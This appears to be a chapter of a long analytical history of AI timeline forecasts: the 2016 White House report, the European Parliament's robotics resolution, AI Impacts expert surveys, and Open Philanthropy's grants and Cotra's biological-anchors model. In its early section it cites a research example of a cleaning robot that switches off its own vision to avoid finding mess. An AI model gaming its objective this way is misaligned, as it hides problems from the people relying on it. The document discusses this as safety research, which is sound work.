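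The Council therefore concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy." It also argued, independently of the date, that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation, it wrote, was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

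If that is right, a government can ignore timelines altogether. The claim is plausible for some measures. The Council wanted a mature profession of AI safety engineering, and it quoted a list of research problems about a cleaning robot that might, for example, switch off its own vision to avoid finding any mess. People who worry about superintelligence want that research too. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the government had recognised the debate and backed longer-term research.

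The claim is much less plausible for research funding. The government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the Council saw a strong case for spending more, which it expected to speed up progress. Someone who feared losing control of the machines might want to fund safety work first and speed up the rest later, or not at all. The Council did not discuss which policies would differ if the fears were justified, so its claim that the policies would be "almost exactly" the same is hard to check.

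### Watching for milestones

The Council planned for the possibility that its forecast was wrong. It recommended that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government follow progress abroad, and that companies warn the government when milestones were likely to be reached soon. It also favoured surveying experts often enough to detect changes in their opinions.

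Some researchers at the workshops had suggested watching for machines that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others had suggested looking for a single method that worked where several had been necessary. The most common specific suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

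These milestones were good choices. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write verse, all with one method and often after seeing only a few examples of the task. The household robot has lagged far behind, but an official who had kept the list would still have had strong evidence within four years that the chasm was narrowing. However, the Council did not specify what the government should do when a milestone was passed, so officials might have responded only with another report.

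The clearest result of the Council's work was another report. The Council had asked for a study of jobs, and in December 2016 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers whom automation would hurt. The administration was therefore willing to act on a forecast when it thought the effects were near, but it left office a month later. Companies had no general duty to tell the government about their most powerful models until President Biden imposed one by executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

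### The sentence that the European Parliament shortened

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee formed a working group in 2015 to draft civil law rules for robots, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a Parliament study of the result. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, was in charge of the text. Her draft of 31 May 2016 dealt largely with legal questions such as who should pay when a robot causes harm.

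Delvaux put the forecast in a recital of the European Parliament draft, one of the opening clauses that give the reasons for a resolution. She wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this might challenge their ability to control their own creation and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species". She cited no survey in that clause, though "a few decades" is roughly consistent with the 2040 median.

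The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee presented on 27 January 2017, kept only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The recital no longer mentioned preparation, control or survival. The full Parliament kept the shorter wording when it adopted its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February. On 12 January, Euronews (2017) was still reporting that the text raised the question of whether AI could overtake human intelligence "within the next few decades".

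The change thus happened in committee, between May and January. The reason has to be inferred from the changes members proposed to the rest of the preamble. In the first batch, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), members from several sides tried to make the text less dramatic. Delvaux proposed cutting her own draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity". Three liberal members, led by Marietje Schaake, wanted to delete an opening reference to Frankenstein's monster and replace a clause on the physical dangers of robots with one on designers' responsibilities. Therese Comodini Cachia, who followed the text for the centre-right, warned that it might be too early for a liability law, which could hinder innovation. One member wanted the text to sound more alarmed, and proposed mentioning Stephen Hawking's objections to AI.

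The committee agreed to cut the reference to prosperity and accepted the liberals' clause on designers. It also adopted a proposed clause about machines with the capacity "to think", but changed the wording to "be trained". It kept the reference to Frankenstein's monster. These decisions suggest that members wanted sober language that would not frighten industry, though they could have had other reasons for rewording the clause about machines. The amendments contain no sign that anyone had seen a later forecast.

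The forecast had little effect on what Parliament asked for. Parliament removed the near date from the final resolution but kept the draft's main requests, a European agency for robotics and AI and a law on liability. Delvaux told Euronews that Europe "urgently" needed a legal framework because robots already affected more and more areas of daily life. The final text also asked for human control over intelligent machines "at all times" and for research into long-term risks, but it omitted the sentence explaining why these might matter so much.

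The resolution was a request to the European Commission, the only body that can propose EU laws. Delano (2017), a Luxembourg magazine, reported that people in Brussels found the draft far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem eager to create an agency or write a liability law. No separate agency followed. The Commission proposed rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Its main AI law, the AI Act, passed in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed the debate. The 2016 recital came before these measures, but nothing else connects it to them.

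### Finland's report for diplomats

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) is less official, because Finland's foreign ministry paid for it and gave advice but didn't write it. Its six writers, led by Sebastian Farquhar, were researchers, mostly with ties to Oxford. It covers existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and has less than a page on AI. The researchers thanked Armstrong, Muehlhauser and Ord, among others, for comments. The 2040 figure therefore reached the ministry through the same small group that had produced many of the forecasts.

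They handled the survey more carefully than the White House had. They quoted its figures for human-level AI and superintelligence, then warned that the sample was small and its selection biased, and that subjective opinions were unreliable. They concluded only that the possibility of superintelligence "ought to be taken seriously". That conclusion would hold even if the true median were 2070, so a survey with those faults can support it.

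The researchers also asked how long preparation takes, which neither the White House nor the European Parliament had done. They noted that a protocol against blinding laser weapons, a modest change to the laws of war, took 12 years to come into force after it was first proposed. They also noted that experts were debating climate change in the 1950s, but governments did not set up an international panel on it until 1988. If AI rules first proposed in 2017 had taken as long as the laser protocol, they would have come into force in 2029, when the survey implies about a 26% chance that human-level machines would already exist. If they had taken as long as the climate panel, they would have come after 2040.

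This is a strong case for starting early, but the report recommends nothing specific to AI. The researchers narrowed 107 ideas to 17, then six, then three: rules for research on cooling the planet, international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general. None of the ideas they describe from the second round onwards was aimed at AI. They explained that few existing governance tools suited such technologies and that nobody knew what new ones should look like. They also dropped a proposal for a body to forecast existential risks worldwide, though the White House wanted some of the same work done for the United States.

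The method may have contributed to this result. After an earlier workshop, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford noted that participants had often given lower ratings to measures that tackled a risk directly, and that this might reflect their expertise. *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017), an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quoted a summary of the report by John Halstead, one of the six. The risks in the quoted summary included volcanoes and asteroids but not AI.

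The project's researchers warned that too many reports end up "gathering dust in cabinets". FHI reported that they took part in a full-day workshop with Finnish government agencies, followed by meetings at the Office of the President and with officials working on arms control. The University of Oxford announced that the researchers wanted a declaration on the present generation's responsibility to manage risks for the future. The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but the connection to the project is weak because seven years had passed and many others had campaigned for such a declaration.

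### Where the arguments part

The texts treat the premises of the usual argument from a date to a policy very differently.

| Premise | White House | European draft, 2016 | European resolution, 2017 | Finnish-funded report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI or beyond may come soon | Very unlikely within 20 years | Possible within a few decades | Possible in the long term | Even chance of human level by 2040, with doubts about the survey |
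| Being unprepared would be costly | Possible but speculative | Loss of control, perhaps extinction | Not stated in the recital | Possibly extinction |
| Preparation takes a long time | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Often decades for international action |
| Useful work can start now | Yes, mostly on present risks | Yes, by implication | Yes, including research on long-term risks | Yes, but only general work on attention and institutions |

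The White House rejected the first premise and interpreted the last in a way that made the first hardly matter. The European Parliament started with the first two premises but removed most of their content. The remaining phrase, "long term", could mean 2040 or 2400, so it gave no reason to act at any particular time. The Finnish-funded researchers accepted the first three premises but could not think of anything useful for diplomats to do about AI itself.

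Even a flawless survey would not have given the researchers a treaty to propose. The White House, by contrast, had a list of useful work, but also a forecast that made that work seem less pressing. A more accurate reading of the survey could have changed how much money and effort the government put into safety research, even if the list had stayed the same.

### Whether "decades away" was reasonable

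In 2016 it was reasonable to say that general AI was probably decades away. The Müller and Bostrom survey and Etzioni's poll both supported that view. No machine could hold a sensible conversation on any subject a person chose, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was not published until June 2017.

But the Council wrote "at least decades", which treats the middle of the experts' range as its lower limit. It had recent evidence that experts could be too cautious. As its own report notes, the best program's error rate on a standard image recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%, and the pace had surprised researchers. AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 had also come years earlier than predicted.

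The Council's technical reasoning has held up less well than its forecast of the date. The Council thought it wrong to extrapolate from success at one task to much broader abilities. Language models later acquired a wide range of abilities largely by training on one narrow task, predicting the next piece of text. As of late 2026, they do much of the intellectual work that the Council had reserved for AGI, and several prominent forecasters expect AGI within a few years.

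Holdren and Smith's forecast runs until October 2036. If "very unlikely" meant a 5% chance, its Brier score (lower is better) will be about 0.90 if general AI arrives by then and almost zero if it does not. The 41% implied by the survey would score 0.35 if it arrives and 0.17 if it does not. The White House may still be right, but it took a much larger risk of being badly wrong than the evidence in its own report justified.

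## The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024

In spring 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked several hundred machine learning researchers when they expected human-level machines. That October, the White House recommended surveying AI experts often enough to notice when they changed their minds. Grace and her colleagues put nearly the same questions to researchers again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Repeating the survey made it possible to track changes in opinion, which Müller and Bostrom's single survey could not do. Respondents also predicted when machines would be able to do dozens of narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to check many of those forecasts.

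### Who received the questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom had surveyed largely people at their own events, but Grace's team wrote to every author they could reach who had recently published at a leading conference. In 2016 and 2022 they used NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. They found that authors from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the wider sample probably does not explain the change in forecast dates that year.

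| Survey | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the forecast date for the full automation of labour (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Both dates then moved much earlier in the 2023 survey, conducted the year after the release of ChatGPT.

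The fourth survey, in December 2024, received 1,580 replies. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". By then the answers were 21 months old, and progress in AI had already made one of the most striking answers out of date.

### From three answers to a curve

Grace's team calculated these dates by combining thousands of responses into one forecast. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half received fixed periods and estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points, each pairing a probability with a number of years.

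The team fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. This is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, in which the probability of a wait of t years is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). The number k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it. A computer tries different values of both until the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's are as small as possible. In 2023 the median answers to the fixed-probability version were 5, 20 and 50 years. For a respondent who gave exactly those answers, k is about 1.6 and θ about 15.5 years, and the curve passes within a percentage point of all three. The curve also gives probabilities for other periods, such as about 24% within ten years and 70% within 30.

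Each respondent's three answers were fitted with a curve that has two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can always match two answers but not always three, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the curves fit badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduces the chance of not reaching it in that time from one in ten to one in several thousand. Adamczewski refitted the replies with curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

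The way the curves are combined matters more. Grace's team took the average probability for each year. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40%, although the middle researcher said 20%. Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. In the fixed-probability group, the mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski tried taking the median probability for each year, which lowers the probabilities for early years and raises them for late ones, but had very little confidence that this was an improvement. Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, since they are arguably two versions of one question.

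| Forecast from the 2023 replies | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey replies support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Someone who would act only once the chance reached 20% would have until 2031 under the 2047 forecast and until 2048 under the 2116 forecast. Adamczewski's reconstruction puts the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) six years earlier than the published 2116.

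The respondents also disagreed more than the headline figure shows. In the pooled figures, a quarter of them gave FAOL less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another put it near 100%, so an average of 50% would match few respondents' views. Yet only 10% said "a lot" when asked how much their view on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's.

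### Tasks against occupations

The 69-year gap between the dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is the best reason not to take either date literally. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what occupation could be left, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents in all three surveys put it more than 60 years later.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when they read the word "occupations", or ignored the instruction to consider what was feasible rather than what would be adopted.

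The disruption clause alone cannot explain the gap. The averaged curves put the probability of HLMI by 2110 at 80% and of FAOL at 50%, so respondents would have to think that a disaster had about a 38% chance of preventing automation that would otherwise have happened by then, which is pessimistic but possible. By 2051, however, the probabilities are just over 50% for HLMI and only 20% for FAOL, which would require a chance of about 60%, and a disaster cannot be more likely to have happened by 2051 than by 2110.

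Asking for years produced different forecasts from asking for probabilities, even with the same definition. In 2023, people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The difference was larger for FAOL. People who named years gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, but people who named probabilities gave a median of only 10% within 50 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the team gave them equal weight in calculating the published forecast of 2047.

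Respondents also estimated, without giving a date, how much of the distance to human level their own branch of AI had covered since they entered it. At that pace, the median time remaining was 19 years, close to the direct forecast for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, though reaching human level in one branch of AI is a much smaller achievement than doing every task.

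The answers about single tasks don't fit the HLMI date either. In 2023 respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, but they expected to wait 27 years, until about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians are paid to attempt such problems, so the date for every task should be no earlier than the date for this one. The commentator thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, fairly called the results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

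The contradictions weaken comparisons between surveys less than they weaken the dates. The questions stayed almost the same, so a fault in the wording should affect every year's answers similarly. In 2023, even the form of the HLMI question that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms combined a year earlier. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, but not that it will arrive in 2047.

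### Who replies

About 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 answered at least one question. One reader of the forum summary *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI's dangers had not opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Grace replied to such doubts in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it implied a rate of only about 10% for a mailing list as long as hers. Another large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. In Grace's survey, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to a question about extinction.

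Her strongest evidence comes from the respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about it.

That check covers opinions about the danger but not about dates. Someone who thinks forecasts of AI progress are worthless, as Dreyfus did when Müller and Bostrom wrote to him, may still decline to answer. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of those who did not reply had declined because of their opinions. They would make up about 9% of everyone contacted. Even if all of them would have given later dates than anyone who answered, including them would move the median date only from the middle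 of the replies to about the 55th percentile of the replies. The poll would have to be badly wrong for this kind of refusal to change the result much.

The response bias that the team could measure made the forecast slightly later rather than earlier. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest.

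Grace concedes that the forecasts vary so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, a more basic weakness that better sampling would not fix. She defends the surveys by arguing that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that a large number of informed guesses is often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. She also thinks the results refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

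### How the milestones turned out

The forecasts for narrower tasks can be tested. The 2016 dates below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and each is the year by which the combined forecast gave the task an even chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
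|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | On time: a program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: robots could fold clothes in 2025, but more slowly than people |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players from video of the screen | 2022 | Missed: DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but took its information directly from the game |
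| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time, with the language models of 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About three years early |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Close: an AI-generated song led a country download chart in 2025, on modest sales |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
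| Prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2060 | Largely met in 2026, about 34 years early |

The near-term forecasts were fairly accurate. If a forecaster gives each task in a set an even chance of being done by a certain year, about half should be done on time. Of the five tasks in the table due by 2026, three were. The *StarCraft* miss may also be less serious than it looks, because the question was whether a laboratory could succeed if it tried, and DeepMind moved on to other work after 2019.

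The forecasts of distant dates were badly wrong, and the two worst were about mathematics. The Putnam is an annual exam for undergraduates in North America, so hard that the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. Todd recounts that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But the 2016 question about mathematical research also required the machine to think of the theorems itself, and solving problems that people have posed does not quite meet that condition.

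A median date leaves a 50% chance of earlier arrival, so an early arrival does not by itself make the forecast a failure. If respondents thought AI was equally likely to succeed at the Putnam task in any year before it had done so, a median of 2050 implies a chance of about 18% by the end of 2025, and events with that probability happen fairly often. The forecast would have misled mainly readers who saw "2050" and made no plans for an earlier date.

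The forecast for famous open problems is harder to excuse. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, roughly four years later than in the 2023 survey if the figures are comparable. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On the same assumption of a steady yearly chance, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of such a result by then, for a Brier score of about 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

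Researchers also predicted the tasks in the wrong order. In 2023 they expected machines to wire a new house in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22 and solve a great open problem in 27. By late 2026 AI had solved such a problem, while electricians were still wiring houses by hand. Respondents may have ranked the tasks by how difficult people find them. Mathematics suits machines better than wiring does because a program can attempt a proof thousands of times and check each attempt with little computation.

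Before this, researchers had been growing more cautious about many tasks. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that the later surveys gave later dates for 15. The caution was understandable, since some of the early forecasts had already proved too early, but it came just before progress sped up. Respondents also had no way to record that AI could already do a task. A gamma curve begins on the day of the survey, so a respondent in October 2023 who thought that ChatGPT could already write a good school essay could only enter a very short wait.

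HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the slowest one, which may well be manual. Early success in mathematics therefore does not show that the HLMI date of 2047 is too late, but it does show that the people closest to the technology could be wrong by nearly three decades about an event less than two years away. Anyone who has only the survey median for HLMI should allow for errors at least that large.

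### Which figures people quoted

In the policy debate that followed ChatGPT's release, the most quoted result of the surveys was the probability of disaster. In March 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein wrote in *The New York Times* that the median expert in the 2022 survey saw a 10% chance that a failure to control AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Later that month the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, wrote in the same newspaper that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Both articles argued that AI was moving faster than society could safely absorb it, and neither based that argument on a date for HLMI.

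The 10% figure that newspapers reported needed more care than it got. Only a fraction of the 738 respondents had answered the question about losing control of AI, because the team showed different versions of the extinction question to random groups. The smaller sample is not a serious problem, since, as Grace points out, using random groups is a sound way to shorten a questionnaire. A better objection is that people who answered a broader version, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, gave a median of 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind.

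When the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, journalists emphasized different figures. VentureBeat led with a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within three years and a 50% chance by 2047. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented a median answer as a collective finding and omitted the words about disempowerment, which some respondents apparently had in mind instead of extinction. Grace regards that simplification as potentially misleading. TIME (2024) profiled her that September and gave more space to the range of tasks and harms she had asked about.

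Scholars mostly quoted the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Two of the six were about the economics of existential risk from AI. A reader who saw only the HLMI date would not have known that respondents to the same survey, when asked a slightly different question, had put the event in the next century.

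Sarma and colleagues, writing for policymakers at RAND in 2026, quoted the 13-year shift in the HLMI date and warned that question wording and the choice of respondents could distort the results. This is probably the most defensible use of the surveys, because the shift is measured between comparable surveys. A government that had followed the White House's 2016 advice would have taken the shift as a reason to review its plans. There is little evidence, however, that any government changed a policy because of it. By the time the figures came out, officials in Washington, London and Brussels were already working on AI rules, and ChatGPT had given them a more vivid reason to do so than a survey could.

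## Open Philanthropy's forecasts and its funding of AI governance

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave a forecast of human-level AI as a reason for its spending, which governments rarely did. In 2016 it made the dangers of advanced AI a priority and published the probability behind that decision. It also published its reasons for many individual grants. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, with a median near 2050. Critics later argued that the organisation had misdirected its money because it expected advanced AI too late.

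### A 10% chance within 20 years

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Transformative AI was somewhat easier to reach than HLMI, because AI could qualify by doing most of the world's existing jobs at about human cost, but also by doing all the work of scientists in one crucial field.

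Existing forecasts had little influence on this judgement. Muehlhauser had reviewed them for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) and found little to rely on. Karnofsky suspected that many respondents to surveys such as Müller and Bostrom's had answered without much thought, and he gave little weight to comparisons between computers and the brain.

Karnofsky relied mainly on long conversations with three friends who were young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list was not clearly long, several of the problems might have the same solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. He thought that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI, and the group's estimates pointed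 to a chance of 10% or more.

Outsiders could not check this reasoning, because the conversations were private and the group had not published its list. Karnofsky conceded that his advisers were not a representative sample. He did say that a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower odds from the advisers, would have lowered his estimate. Most earlier forecasters had not offered that much. The technical judgement has held up well. Karnofsky's advisers took seriously the possibility that a few general methods would cover most applications of AI, while the White House thought in the same year that each application seemed to need its own methods.

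### Why 10% was enough

Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes the case for acting on such a small chance. Open Philanthropy compared causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance that work on AI would matter within 20 years cuts its expected value to a tenth. The work can still beat a project that is certain to matter if the stakes are more than ten times as high, and Karnofsky thought they were far higher than in any of the American policy causes he had considered.

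He also regarded 20 years as urgent for a philanthropist. Grants that help a research field grow often take decades to produce results, so a funder who waits for clear signs of the technology may start too late. He said that if he had thought the chance within 20 years was negligible, he would still have funded work on AI but given it lower priority. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because a decision-maker explained at the time how a different forecast would have changed his decision.

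Karnofsky had previously criticised arguments that resemble "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action because of a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He said this case was different because 10% was not tiny and he could tell it apart from smaller chances. For example, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

Five months later, the White House called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. That estimate may not have been far from Karnofsky's minimum of 10%, especially since his target was easier to reach. They disagreed mostly about what a small chance justifies. The White House saw little reason to change policy, while Karnofsky committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause that year.

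### The grants to OpenAI and Georgetown

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, to be paid over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the forecast as one reason for the grant's size. Open Philanthropy reasoned that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, "within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner", and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important in that case. The wording implies that the funder expected a later date but was paying for influence in case AI came sooner.

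Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from OpenAI's use of the money. OpenAI already had $1 billion in pledges, so the $30 million grant was unlikely to decide whether it survived. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from a funder concerned about safety.

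The grant also had a conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Amodei had by then joined OpenAI. He and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important laboratories largely on its advisers' views, so Amodei had helped to supply both the forecast and the case for his employer. The two judgements were therefore not independent, though this doesn't make either of them wrong.

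The largest early grant for AI policy came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, led the center. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that if AI kept progressing quickly, officials would face more demands for action and would need good advice. It worried that national security officials thought too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races.

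That explanation contains no date or probability for transformative AI. It refers readers to Karnofsky's essays, so the 2016 forecast was part of the background, but advice to officials would have been useful even if human-level AI were 60 years away. The evidence that the forecast influenced this grant is therefore weaker than the evidence that it influenced the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy also feared that CSET's work might lead to premature regulation, a general concern Karnofsky had held in 2016. It was funding knowledgeable people who could respond later rather than support for any particular law.

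| Recipient | Date | Amount | Timeline in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years | Yes, within 20 years or sooner |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Not in the summary of the grant |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | None |
| CSET | January and August 2021 | $8 million and $38.92 million | Not in the summaries of the grants |

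Some of the people involved later became influential. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst and one of CSET's founding staff, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, though he returned within days. Matheny went on to lead RAND. These careers show that the grants helped place people near important decisions, but not that a forecast date affected what they decided.

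### From the brain to a date

Karnofsky's 10% was a judgement, with no calculation that others could rerun. Cotra (2020) set out to provide one in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody could afford it. Moravec and his successors had mostly estimated the computation needed to run a mind rather than train one.

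Her calculation began with the brain, which she put at roughly 10^15 operations per second, with a wide margin of error. She assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as many, because engineers' designs were probably less efficient than evolution's. She then inferred its size from the largest neural networks of the time, which gave about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Larger networks need more examples to learn from, so the total is:

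training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second of human-speed thought, or 10^16. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples needed, which researchers had estimated from experiments with smaller networks. H is the "horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether the system did well. The horizon is very short for a system that predicts the next word, but it might be years for one that learns to run a company. A horizon a thousand times as long means that training takes a thousand times as much computation.

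Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, so she used short, medium and long versions. She added three other quantities from biology and gave each of the six "anchors" a weight.

| Anchor | Basis | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula above, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
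| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula above, with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Formula above, with feedback in months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The lifetime anchor was one of the figures that needed adjusting. A brain running at 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 had already used more than a tenth of that in 2020 without having a transformative effect, so Cotra raised the estimate.

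The medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight, can be followed all the way to a date.

1. Training takes 3 × 10^34 operations with 2020 methods. At 10^16 operations per second of thought, that equals about 95 billion years of experience.
2. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $300 quadrillion, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output.
3. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold saving. By 2040 it falls to 3 × 10^31 operations.
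4. The computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. By 2045 a dollar buys about 10^20 operations, and the training costs $300 billion.
5. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to about 1% of the largest national economy. For the United States that would be roughly $400 billion by 2045, so the training becomes affordable at about that time.

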